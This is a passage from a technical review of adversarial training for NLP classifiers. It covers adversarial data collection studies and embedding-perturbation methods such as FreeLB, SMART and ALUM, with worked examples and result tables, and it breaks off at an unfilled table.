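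Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used this kind of retraining to diagnose why models fail. They took models already trained on a task, trained them a little further (fine-tuning) on a few examples from a challenge set, and tested them on both the challenge set and the original data. If the model quickly does well on both, the original training data probably just lacked such examples. If accuracy on both stays the same, the weakness probably lies in the model. If accuracy on the original data falls, the two datasets differ in a way that makes it hard for one model to fit both.

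The experiments produced all three outcomes. Two stress tests add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. After fine-tuning on only 100 examples of either, ESIM, an older inference model, recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost and remained accurate on the original data. Fine-tuning hardly helped with misspelled words. Fine-tuning on 400 SQuAD examples with distractors closed more than 60% of the gap between BiDAF's scores with and without distractors, but its score on the original questions fell by 7%.

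On the numerical reasoning test, ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, which is hardly enough to learn arithmetic, and became substantially worse on the original data. Liu and colleagues found that a program with three simple rules could score above 80% on this test. The hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the examples, and 95% of those are labelled "neutral". RoBERTa's 80.6% on the same test after training on *Adversarial NLI* is therefore weaker evidence of numerical skill than it appears, although RoBERTa did not train on the test's own examples.

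*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the same trade-off in a different task, judging statements about tables. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on altered tests but lowered its accuracy on the original ones.

### Hard examples already in the data

Selecting examples from ordinary training data avoids the problem of an artificial form. In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues trained a model once on a dataset and recorded the probability it gave each example's correct label at the end of every epoch. They call the mean of these probabilities the example's confidence and the standard deviation its variability. If the probabilities over five epochs are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the confidence is 0.50 and the variability 0.29.

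An example like this, on which the model's predictions keep changing, is "ambiguous". Most examples are "easy to learn", with high confidence and low variability. Examples with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", often because their labels are wrong. Selecting the examples with the highest loss would therefore pick up many labelling mistakes.

They then trained RoBERTa-large models from scratch on a third of the data, chosen in different ways. In WinoGrande, a model must choose which of two names or nouns fits a blank in a sentence. WSC is an older, independently made test of the same skill.

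| Training data from WinoGrande | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the examples gave slightly better results on the independent test than training on the whole dataset. On SNLI, it raised accuracy on a separate diagnostic test from 61.8% to 63.5%. These gains are small, and easy examples are necessary too. When the training set was less than a quarter of WinoGrande and contained only the most ambiguous examples, training failed, and replacing some of them with easy ones fixed it.

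Selecting examples from a dataset cannot supply a kind of failure that the dataset lacks. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tried to get around this by selecting the most ambiguous examples from a challenge set instead, SQuAD with distractors. They report that fine-tuning a small model on these examples improved its score on the full challenge set with minimal loss on other tests. But they fine-tuned on up to 700 of the set's 1,787 examples and seem to have included those same examples when measuring the improvement, which would inflate the result.

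### A randomised comparison

Most studies of human-written adversarial data compare it with older datasets written by other people about other texts, so the datasets differ in many ways at once. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed these differences by assigning writers at random to three groups. One group tried to fool the model BERT, one tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and one wrote questions without seeing a model. All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Base pay was the same, but each question that fooled the model earned a bonus, and writers who fooled it with all five questions doubled their pay. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

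The researchers counted how many questions about each passage had fooled BERT, then built three training sets with that many questions per passage, 11,330 in total. One set contained the questions that had fooled BERT, another contained randomly selected questions from the same writers, and the third contained randomly selected questions from the writers who had seen no model. They did the same for ELECTRA. The table gives results for RoBERTa trained on the BERT sets, averaged over ten runs. Only exact matches count as correct answers. The first three tests come from an earlier project in which people wrote questions to fool the model named.

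| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same writers | Questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Adversarial, against BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial, against BiDAF | 46.3% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
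| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on adversarial questions gave clearly better results on the adversarial tests and usually worse results elsewhere. The last five rows come from a collection of 12 datasets. BERT scored significantly higher on 9 of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones, and by more than 10 points on six. DROP is an exception, but it resembles the adversarial tests because its makers also used a model as an opponent.

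More surprisingly, a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions usually trained a better model than only those that had fooled a model (middle column). Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model shapes the data more than succeeding does.

One reason is that writers learn which topics to avoid. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates and people. In the development set of ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 among the questions that fooled BERT. The random selection fell between, with 103 and 182. A model trained only on successful attacks therefore gets less practice with common kinds of question. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute. If the key is wrong, a correct answer from the model can be counted as a successful attack, so errors should be more common among the successes. Other people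 checked only about a fifth of the questions.

Adversarial data matched ordinary data on more of the 12 datasets when the researchers added the new questions to 23,100 existing ones than when they trained on the new questions alone. Adding adversarial data to ordinary data is evidently safer than replacing ordinary data with it.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few, since a model that improves after each round should lead writers to new kinds of failure. To make many rounds practical, they limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books and asked only whether a hypothesis followed from the paragraph.

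The researchers ran three versions in parallel for 20 rounds. Writers in the first saw no model, writers in the second faced the same RoBERTa-large model throughout, and writers in the third faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Writers produced 11,000 hypotheses in each version. At least three other people then labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label, and about 7,000 per version remained after this step.

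For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, without a model to write against. The hypotheses were meant to be difficult, but unlike the examples in the *Adversarial NLI* test sets, they were not selected because a particular model had failed on them. Individual human judges answered 93.2% of them correctly.

After each of the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After round 20, the model trained on data from the updated opponent reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model reached about 79%. The model trained on data from the fixed opponent scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The adversarial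 examples cost about twice as much each, but buying more ordinary data would not have helped much after the levelling off.

The writers' success rate measures robustness to people more directly. It stayed roughly constant against the fixed model but fell over the rounds against the updated model. The updated models had become harder to fool, at least for people writing about these ten paragraphs.

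The adversarial hypotheses were also more varied and contained fewer clues to the label. A classifier shown only the hypothesis could guess the label 75.4% of the time when writers worked without a model, compared with 69.7% when they wrote against the updated model. The adversarial data also helped ALBERT, a different successor to BERT, which reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data written against the fixed model and 85.8% with data written against the updated one.

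The earlier study may have stopped too soon, since ordinary data was also ahead in the first four rounds of the 20-round study. Updating the model cannot fully explain the different results, because the 20-round study also collected data against a fixed model, much like the one in the randomised study, and that data still beat ordinary data in the end.

The number of examples per paragraph probably matters as well. Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700 training examples per paragraph, whereas the BERT training sets in the randomised study had about three questions per passage. People writing hundreds of examples about one paragraph are likely to repeat themselves, and having to fool a model that already gets the obvious examples right pushes them to look further.

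The tests also measured different things. The 20-round test used new hypotheses about familiar paragraphs, while the 12 question-answering datasets mostly used unfamiliar texts and other styles of question. When Wallace and colleagues tested their three final models on HANS and part of MNLI, two inference datasets with other passages, the models scored about the same as each other and as the model they had started from. The two studies' results are therefore more consistent than they first appear. Many rounds of adversarial writing can cover a narrow subject more thoroughly than ordinary writing does, but neither study found that the benefit carries over to other material.

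### Imitating human attackers

Human attacks are expensive, but a program might learn to produce more of them. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a text generator, on the 16,900 training examples from round 1 of *Adversarial NLI*. They added its output to BERT-large's training data and tested the result on the human attacks from rounds 2 and 3, which neither model had been trained on. They chose a generator no better at the task than BERT so that any improvement would come from the data and not from a more capable model's knowledge.

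In direct imitation, the generator receives a passage and a label and learns to reproduce the hypothesis a person wrote for that pair. In imitation with controlled exploration, a small classifier also checks the text during generation and steers each new token towards the intended label. The output is often a mixture of phrases from old attacks. For example, the generator combined a hypothesis about the population of Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

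For comparison, they also made training examples by running TextFooler and BERT-Attack on the round 1 data.

| Added to BERT's training data, which already included round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler examples | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack examples | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
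| Imitation with controlled exploration | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training on imitations of human attacks raised accuracy on later human attacks by 7 to 11 points, while training on word substitutions did not help and badly damaged accuracy on round 1. This is the most direct evidence that robustness to synonym search does not protect against human writers, but it does not show that every kind of search fails. Only 51% of the 100 TextFooler examples that Sinha and colleagues checked by hand had the correct label. Ivgi and Berant's stricter filters kept far more labels intact, and their best models trained on fresh examples throughout, which Sinha and colleagues did not try.

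Wrong labels cannot fully explain the difference either, because only 39% of the examples from direct imitation had the correct label, and those examples helped. Attack success did not predict which examples would help either. TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled the original BERT model 96% of the time, compared with 76% for those from direct imitation. Sinha and colleagues call these findings surprising but do not explain them. The imitations may have taught BERT how human attackers tend to phrase examples of each label. The accuracies in the table are no higher than RoBERTa reached on the same two rounds without access to the passages, although that model had trained on all three rounds of human data.

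The gains were also less convincing on hate speech, the other task tested. The metric was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Controlled exploration raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on two later rounds of human attacks, which is within the margin of error. Direct imitation did not improve AUC on either round.

The method still needs a fair number of human-written attacks to copy. With 1,024 human examples, direct imitation raised accuracy on rounds 2 and 3 of *Adversarial NLI* to about 36%, but with 100 or 200 it did not help. All these tests used attacks that people had written years earlier against other models. Nobody asked new writers to attack the retrained BERT, so its resistance to people who can see its answers and adapt remains unknown.

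## The case for perturbing embeddings instead of words

A search program may run a model thousands of times to find one text that fools it, and human writers usually need several attempts. A single gradient calculation finds a harmful shift of the embeddings, using about as much compute as an ordinary training step. Ivgi and Berant's online searches made training on IMDB 58 to 271 times slower, while the best-known embedding methods make training roughly 1.5 to 3 times slower.

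Researchers who shift embeddings also worry less about wrong labels. About half of the TextFooler examples that Sinha and colleagues checked no longer matched their labels. A very small shift barely changes the input, so *FreeLB* assumes that the correct answer stays the same. However, nobody can check this by reading the example.

*FreeLB* also calls an attacker who shifts embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because shifting embeddings can produce inputs that no choice of words would. This is true only if the permitted shifts are large enough to reach the embeddings of reworded texts.

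### One gradient step by hand

A toy sentiment classifier reads a single word. The word's embedding is (1.0, 0.5), the classifier's weights are (2, −1), and the correct label is "positive". The classifier multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get a score z, then converts the score to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An attacker may shift the embedding by a distance of up to 0.3.

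1. The score is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. This gives "positive" a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20.
2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is −(1 − 0.82) × (2, −1), or about (−0.36, 0.18). The loss therefore rises when the first number falls and the second grows.
3. The gradient has a length of 0.41. Dividing it by that length and multiplying by 0.3 gives the shift (−0.27, 0.13).
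4. The shifted embedding is about (0.73, 0.63). Its score is 0.83, the probability of "positive" falls to 0.70, and the loss rises to 0.36.

The classifier still gets the shifted point right, and the shift would need a length of 0.67 to change its answer.

The direction of the shift matters, because a shift of the same length at right angles to the weights would leave the score at 1.5.

### The first version for text

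Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied this step to a recurrent network, an older kind of model that reads a text one word at a time. They joined the embeddings of a whole text into one long list of numbers, s, and calculated the shift r as

$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)$$

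Here ‖g‖₂ is the length of g, and the hat on θ means that the parameters stay fixed during this calculation. Since g points towards a higher probability for the correct label y, the minus sign makes the attack move in the opposite direction. The radius ε limits the length of the shift over the whole text, so a large shift of one word leaves less for the others. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss on the shifted embeddings.

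In this set-up, training could make the shifts harmless just by making the embeddings bigger. In the toy classifier, an embedding of (10, 5) with weights of (0.2, −0.1) also gives a score of 1.5, but the worst shift of length 0.3 now lowers the score by 0.07 instead of 0.67. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the embeddings. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of the embeddings, counting each word in proportion to its frequency, then subtracted the mean from each embedding and divided by the standard deviation.

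They tested the method on IMDB, with 25,000 labelled training reviews and another 50,000 without labels.

| Training method | Reviews used for the shifts | Error on unaltered test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 7.39% |
| Random shifts | Labelled | 7.20% |
| Random shifts | Labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
| Gradient shifts | Labelled | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial training | Labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |

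Random shifts helped much less than shifts along the gradient. Miyato and colleagues explain that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. An average IMDB review has 239 words, and their model used 256 numbers per word, so the space has about 61,000 dimensions. A random shift in that space typically has only about 1/250 of its length along the gradient.

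These results all measure clean accuracy. Miyato and colleagues proposed the method purely as regularisation, a way to stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They wrote that they did not intend it as a defence, because an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

### Penalising a change in the prediction

The last row of the table uses a method that Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, developed on images. It replaces the correct label with the model's own current prediction, so it also works on unlabelled data. The penalty for a shift r is

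$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid x; \hat\theta)\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid x + r; \theta)\,\big]$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. In the toy classifier, the shift that lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.82 to 0.70 has a penalty of 0.038. The opposite shift, which would raise that probability to 0.90, has a penalty of 0.029. The method therefore discourages any large change in the prediction near a training example, including a change towards the right answer.

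Finding the worst shift is slightly harder than before because the gradient at the starting point gives no direction to follow. With no shift, the two predictions are identical, so the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

Miyato and colleagues get round this by using curvature. For small shifts, the penalty is approximately ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst direction is the one in which the penalty curves upwards most steeply, which is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Calculating H for a large input would be far too slow, so they approximate this direction as follows:

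1. Choose a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the input a tiny distance in that direction (10⁻⁶ in their experiments) and calculate the gradient of the penalty there. The result is roughly proportional to Hd.
3. Rescale the gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary, then multiply d by ε to get the shift.

Each repetition turns d further towards the worst direction. They found that one repetition was enough and that the method took at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

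For text, Miyato and colleagues applied the same procedure to the normalised embeddings. Unlabelled data did not always help. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review snippets, the label-based method reduced the error from 17.9% to 16.8%, but the virtual one raised it to 19.1%. There were fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets and nearly 8 million unlabelled reviews, and the researchers suspect that the penalty on the unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on the labelled snippets. A model can always satisfy the penalty by making the same prediction for every input, so it needs enough labelled data to counteract this. Using both losses together reduced the error to 16.6%.

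### Projected gradient descent

In the toy classifier, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so one step finds the worst shift exactly. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the embedding moves, and one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. *FreeLB* gives the rule for embeddings as

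$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_t), y)}{\|\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_t), y)\|_F}\right)$$

X is the table of embeddings for the text, δ is the shift, α is the length of each step, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If a step makes the shift longer than the radius ε, the projection Π shortens it to length ε. For example, if ε is 0.3 and α is 0.2, two steps in the same direction would give a shift of length 0.4, which the projection shortens to 0.3.

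Mądry and colleagues showed on images why the extra steps can matter. At large radii, networks trained on single-step examples learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD. To test how much PGD itself might miss, they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme values, so gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find a much higher loss, though an isolated point with one could still exist. *FreeLB* reports a similar result for RoBERTa's embeddings, where PGD reached almost the same loss from 100 random starts.

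The inner maximum in the min-max objective seems fairly easy to approximate over a small ball of embeddings, whereas it is infeasible to find over a large set of texts. The drawback is the added compute, because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the model.

### FreeLB in full

When a computer calculates the gradient with respect to the embeddings, it can get the gradient with respect to the parameters at almost no extra cost. Standard PGD training discards the parameter gradients from every step and updates the model using only the final shift. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps them all. For each batch of training texts, it works as follows:

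1. Draw a random starting shift δ₀, with each of its N numbers between −ε/√N and ε/√N. Its length is typically about 0.58ε. Set a running total g to zero.
2. Run the model on the shifted embeddings and calculate the loss for the correct label.
3. Run backwards through the model once to get the gradients with respect to both the parameters and the shift.
4. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to g, where K is the number of steps.
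5. Update the shift with the PGD rule.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until they have run K times, then update the parameters once: θ ← θ − τg, where τ is the learning rate.

The update is the same as if the batch had contained K shifted copies of every text, which explains the name. The procedure approximately minimises

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t \in I_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t), y\big)\right]$$

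where I_t contains the shifts that are within ε of zero and within αt of the random start.

An earlier method, FreeAT, also reused the gradients, but it updated the parameters after every step. Each perturbation was therefore slightly out of date, because it was computed for the previous parameters. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the parameters fixed until all K steps are finished.

The attack is milder than "multiple steps" suggests, because the first shift is random and the procedure never trains on the last one it calculates. On MNLI, SST-2 and two other tasks, *FreeLB* used K = 2, so half of each update came from a random shift and half from a shift one gradient step away from it.

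Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. If different parts are off at each step of the attack, each step is computed against a different network, so FreeLB keeps the same parts off for all K steps. On RTE, a small inference dataset, accuracy was 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.1% with FreeLB when dropout changed between steps, and 88.1% with FreeLB when it was held fixed. Results varied by more than a point between runs, so the difference between the two FreeLB results is not conclusive.

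### SMART and ALUM

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, brought the label-free penalty to the fine-tuning of large pre-trained models such as BERT. Their main objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f(x_i;\theta), y_i\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta), f(x_i;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered text. The second is the largest change in the prediction that a permitted shift can cause, weighted by λ. For classifiers, ℓ_s measures this change by adding the KL divergences in both directions. A shift is permitted if it keeps each number in the embedding within ε of its original value. FreeLB instead trains only on shifted embeddings and tries to keep the model's predicted labels correct.

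SMART approximates the maximum with a single step from a random start. The step moves the coordinate with the largest gradient by 0.001, but the radius is only 0.00001. Projection cuts the step back, so most coordinates with more than a tiny gradient end up at the edge of the permitted range.

SMART also penalizes updates that move the model's predictions on unaltered text too far from those of a running average of its earlier versions. This penalty doesn't involve adversarial examples. Jiang and colleagues added it because fine-tuning on a small dataset can quickly erase what a model learned in pre-training.

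In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced ALUM, which drops this second penalty and extends the first to pre-training. When BERT fills in hidden words during pre-training, the label is the original word, though many others would often have fitted equally well. A penalty based on the model's own prediction doesn't treat the original word as the only correct answer, and they found that it worked better than an attack on the label. They gave the penalty a weight of 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning.

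They also trained in two stages, with ordinary pre-training first and the penalty added later. Each step with the penalty took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one.

### Gains in clean accuracy

Most of the evidence from the original experiments concerns unaltered text. GLUE is a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI. *FreeLB* reports that BERT-base's overall score on the hidden GLUE test sets rose from 78.3 to 79.4, and that a group of seven RoBERTa-large models per task scored 88.8, compared with 88.5 for ordinary RoBERTa.

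The next table gives development-set results for RoBERTa-large on four of the tasks. The CoLA task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The ALUM model had extra adversarial pre-training, followed by ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training method | MNLI (393,000 training examples) | QNLI (108,000) | CoLA (8,500) | RTE (2,500) |
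|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 94.7 | 68.0 | 86.6 |
| PGD | 90.5 | 94.9 | 69.7 | 87.4 |
| FreeAT | 90.0 | 94.7 | 68.8 | 86.7 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 95.0 | 71.1 | 88.1 |
| SMART | 91.1 | 95.6 | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| ALUM | 90.9 | 95.1 | 68.2 | 87.3 |

The gains are under a point on the two large datasets and reach several points on the small ones. SMART's large development-set gain on RTE seems to overstate the benefit, because its score on the hidden test set was 87.9, slightly below the 88.2 of an ordinary RoBERTa ensemble. However, that comparison favors the ensemble, since SMART was a single model.

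It is also unclear how much of SMART's gain on RTE comes from adversarial shifts. Jiang and colleagues removed one penalty at a time and retrained BERT-base:

| Version | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5 | 63.5 |
| Full SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 |
| Without the adversarial penalty | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| Without the penalty on large updates | 85.4 | 71.2 |

On RTE, the model kept nearly all of its improvement without the adversarial penalty. Either penalty alone seems to be enough on such a small dataset, unless another difference in the training set-up accounts for part of the gain. The adversarial penalty clearly mattered more on MNLI.

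ALUM has a better control for the extra computing time. Liu and colleagues pre-trained one BERT-base model for 1 million ordinary steps, another for 1.6 million, and a third for 1 million steps with the adversarial penalty in the second half. The last two took about the same time to train. They then fine-tuned all three models in the ordinary way. The first two columns of results are for unaltered text, and the other three are for datasets that people or programs built to be hard for models. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the right continuation of a passage.

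| Pre-training | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI | SQuAD with distractors (F1) | *Adversarial NLI* | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million ordinary steps | 88.5 | 84.5 | 54.0 | 47.4 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 million ordinary steps | 89.6 | 85.0 | 56.2 | 47.8 | 40.3 |
| ALUM | 90.8 | 85.8 | 60.4 | 50.1 | 44.0 |

About half of ALUM's advantage over the original BERT model on SQuAD disappears when ordinary training runs for the same amount of time, but the remaining gain of 1.2 points is still evidence for the method. For RoBERTa, which had already trained on far more text, 100,000 extra steps of ordinary training hardly changed MNLI accuracy (90.2% to 90.3%), while the same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%.

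### Gains under attack

ALUM improved performance more on the hard datasets than on unaltered text. On Jia and Liang's distractors, its F1 score was 4.2 points higher than that of the model with the same training time, while on the original questions it was 1.2 points higher. So the improvement on distractors is probably more than a side effect of a better model. The distractors still lowered the ALUM model's F1 score by 30 points.

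However, these datasets are fixed, and their makers wrote or selected the examples against other models. An attacker who could query the ALUM model would look for that model's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues mention in their introduction that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%, but neither their experiments nor those for SMART include TextFooler or any other search program.

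The reported gains for RoBERTa-large on *Adversarial NLI* are also too high. Liu and colleagues report that ALUM improved accuracy by 7.3 points, from 49.7% to 57.0%, and Jiang and colleagues report a gain of 7.4 points for SMART. But the 49.7% appears to be RoBERTa's score on only the examples from writers whom Nie and colleagues kept out of the training data. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test, so the gains are 3.3 points for ALUM and 3.4 for SMART. ALUM's gain comes entirely from the second and third rounds, because it scored 1.5 points lower than RoBERTa on the first.

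*FreeLB* measures robustness only in the embedding space. It uses a 2,000-step PGD attack to search for the largest rise in loss near each development example that all the compared models labelled correctly. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, the median rise was 0.0102 for the ordinary model, 0.0057 after PGD training and 0.0036 after FreeLB. On CoLA, it was 0.0006, 0.0128 and 0.0001. FreeLB had the lowest median on all three datasets tested, while PGD training made the CoLA model about 20 times more sensitive than ordinary training did. These results show that FreeLB makes the loss flatter around the original embeddings, but not that it protects a model against changed words.

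### Why accuracy rises

On images, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR10 network labelled 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. They explain that a model must separate whole regions around the training examples instead of single points, which can require a much more complicated boundary. Some of the small networks they trained against PGD predicted the same class for every picture.

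One explanation for the opposite result on text is that fine-tuning often trains a very large model on few labelled examples. RoBERTa-large has 356 million parameters, for example, and RTE has 2,500 training examples. Penalising sudden changes in the prediction makes it harder for the model to memorise those examples. The large gains on small datasets fit this account, although those tasks differ in other ways too. Jiang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by varying the amount of data within a single task, using a BERT model already trained on several other tasks. SMART raised accuracy from 82.1% to 82.7% with 549 SNLI examples, and from 91.5% to 91.6% with all 549,367. The pattern did not hold on SciTail, a set of science questions, where the gains were between 0.2 and 0.4 points whatever the amount of data.

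*FreeLB* offers a theoretical version of the same idea. It cites a proof that a learning method's generalisation error may be up to √T times smaller if its output does not change under T different transformations. Training on two or three shifts per text encourages this stability but does not guarantee it.

Adversarial training may also improve the embeddings. Ordinary pre-training puts "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences. In the recurrent network of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" after ordinary training on IMDB, the 19th-nearest after adversarial training, and the 21st-nearest after virtual adversarial training. When words with opposite meanings are close together, a small shift can turn a positive review into something like a negative one. Training on the worst shifts therefore pushes these words apart, which would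 also help on unaltered reviews.

Liu and colleagues suggest two further reasons but leave the theory to future work. The first is that pre-training uses unlabelled text, whereas most studies that found a conflict between accuracy and robustness used only labelled data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because FreeLB and SMART raised accuracy while perturbing only labelled examples. The second is that perturbed embeddings may tend to stay "on the manifold", the region of the space where realistic inputs lie, so that training on them would resemble training on more real data. None of these studies measured whether the perturbed embeddings stay in that region.

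Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on images, so the contrast between text and images is less sharp than it first appears. Miyato and colleagues found that virtual adversarial training reduced the error on unaltered images from 6.67% to 5.81% on CIFAR10 and from 1.11% to 0.64% on MNIST. Training against an attack on the correct label also reduced the MNIST error, to 0.71%.

A likely reason for the difference is that the researchers had different goals. Mądry and colleagues were building a defence, so they chose a radius large enough for a serious attack and accepted the loss of accuracy. Miyato and colleagues chose the radius that gave the best accuracy on held-out reviews, and *FreeLB* lists a separate best setting for each task. SMART and ALUM let each number in an embedding change by at most 0.00001. Even in BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, the two closest tokens in the vocabulary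 are 3,000 times further apart than that.

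## Whether a region around an embedding covers real word changes

With a radius as small as the one in SMART or ALUM, the region around a word's embedding contains no other word. Training on shifted embeddings can then protect a model against a substitution only if researchers enlarge or reshape the region until it contains the new word, or if the smoothness that the model learns inside the region continues beyond its edge. Text-space training does not depend on either, because it adds the substitutions that a search finds directly to the training data.

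### A synonym outside the ball

The toy classifier from the previous section has weights (2, −1) and gives the word at (1.0, 0.5) a score of 1.5. Suppose that word has a synonym at (0.3, 0.9). The synonym's score is 2 × 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.43 and misclassifies the synonym. The two words are √(0.7² + 0.4²) = 0.81 apart, so training with a radius of 0.3 around the first word doesn't reach the synonym.

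A radius of 0.85 would include the synonym, but it would also include a word of opposite meaning at (0.4, 1.1), which is 0.849 away. Training would then push the model to call that word positive as well. A radius of 0.82 would happen to include the synonym and exclude the opposite, but the same radius has to work for every word in the vocabulary.

The straight line between the word and its synonym contains both of them and is 0.22 away from the opposite word. A model can easily separate the line from the opposite word. For example, a classifier with weights of (−4, −7) and a constant of 8.4 gives every point on the line a score of 0.9 and the opposite word a score of −0.9.

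Training within a small ball might still protect words outside it. The toy classifier's score falls by at most 2.24 per unit of distance, the length of its weight vector. If training within a radius of 0.3 reduced that slope to 1.8 and kept the word's score at 1.5, no point within 0.83 of the word could change the answer, so the synonym would be safe even though it lies outside the training radius. This works because a linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, but a deep network can be flat near its training examples and steep further out.

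Longer texts are harder to cover because FreeLB's radius limits the shift of the whole text. Replacing m words with synonyms that are each a distance d away shifts the text by d√m, so covering ten such replacements at a distance of 0.81 would require a radius of 2.55.

### Balls, boxes and hulls

Checking coverage in a real model requires the radius and the distances between synonyms in the same units. Papers usually state the radius, but the distances are harder to find. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) looks for a word's synonyms among its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. That limit is a maximum, so the typical distance between synonyms may be much smaller, and it does not carry over to BERT's embeddings.

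*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compared a ball, a box and a convex hull as the region around a word's embedding, using IMDB reviews. The ball let each word's vector move by up to a fixed radius, and the paper reports the best result among radii from 0.1 to 1. The box was the smallest axis-aligned box containing a word and all its listed synonyms. The convex hull is the smallest convex region containing them, which is a line segment for two words and a triangle for three. The models were a recurrent network (LSTM) and a convolutional network (CNN), which processes a few neighbouring words at a time. A genetic algorithm attacked both models, using the same synonym list as the box and the hull.

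| Training region | LSTM, clean | LSTM, under attack | CNN, clean | CNN, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
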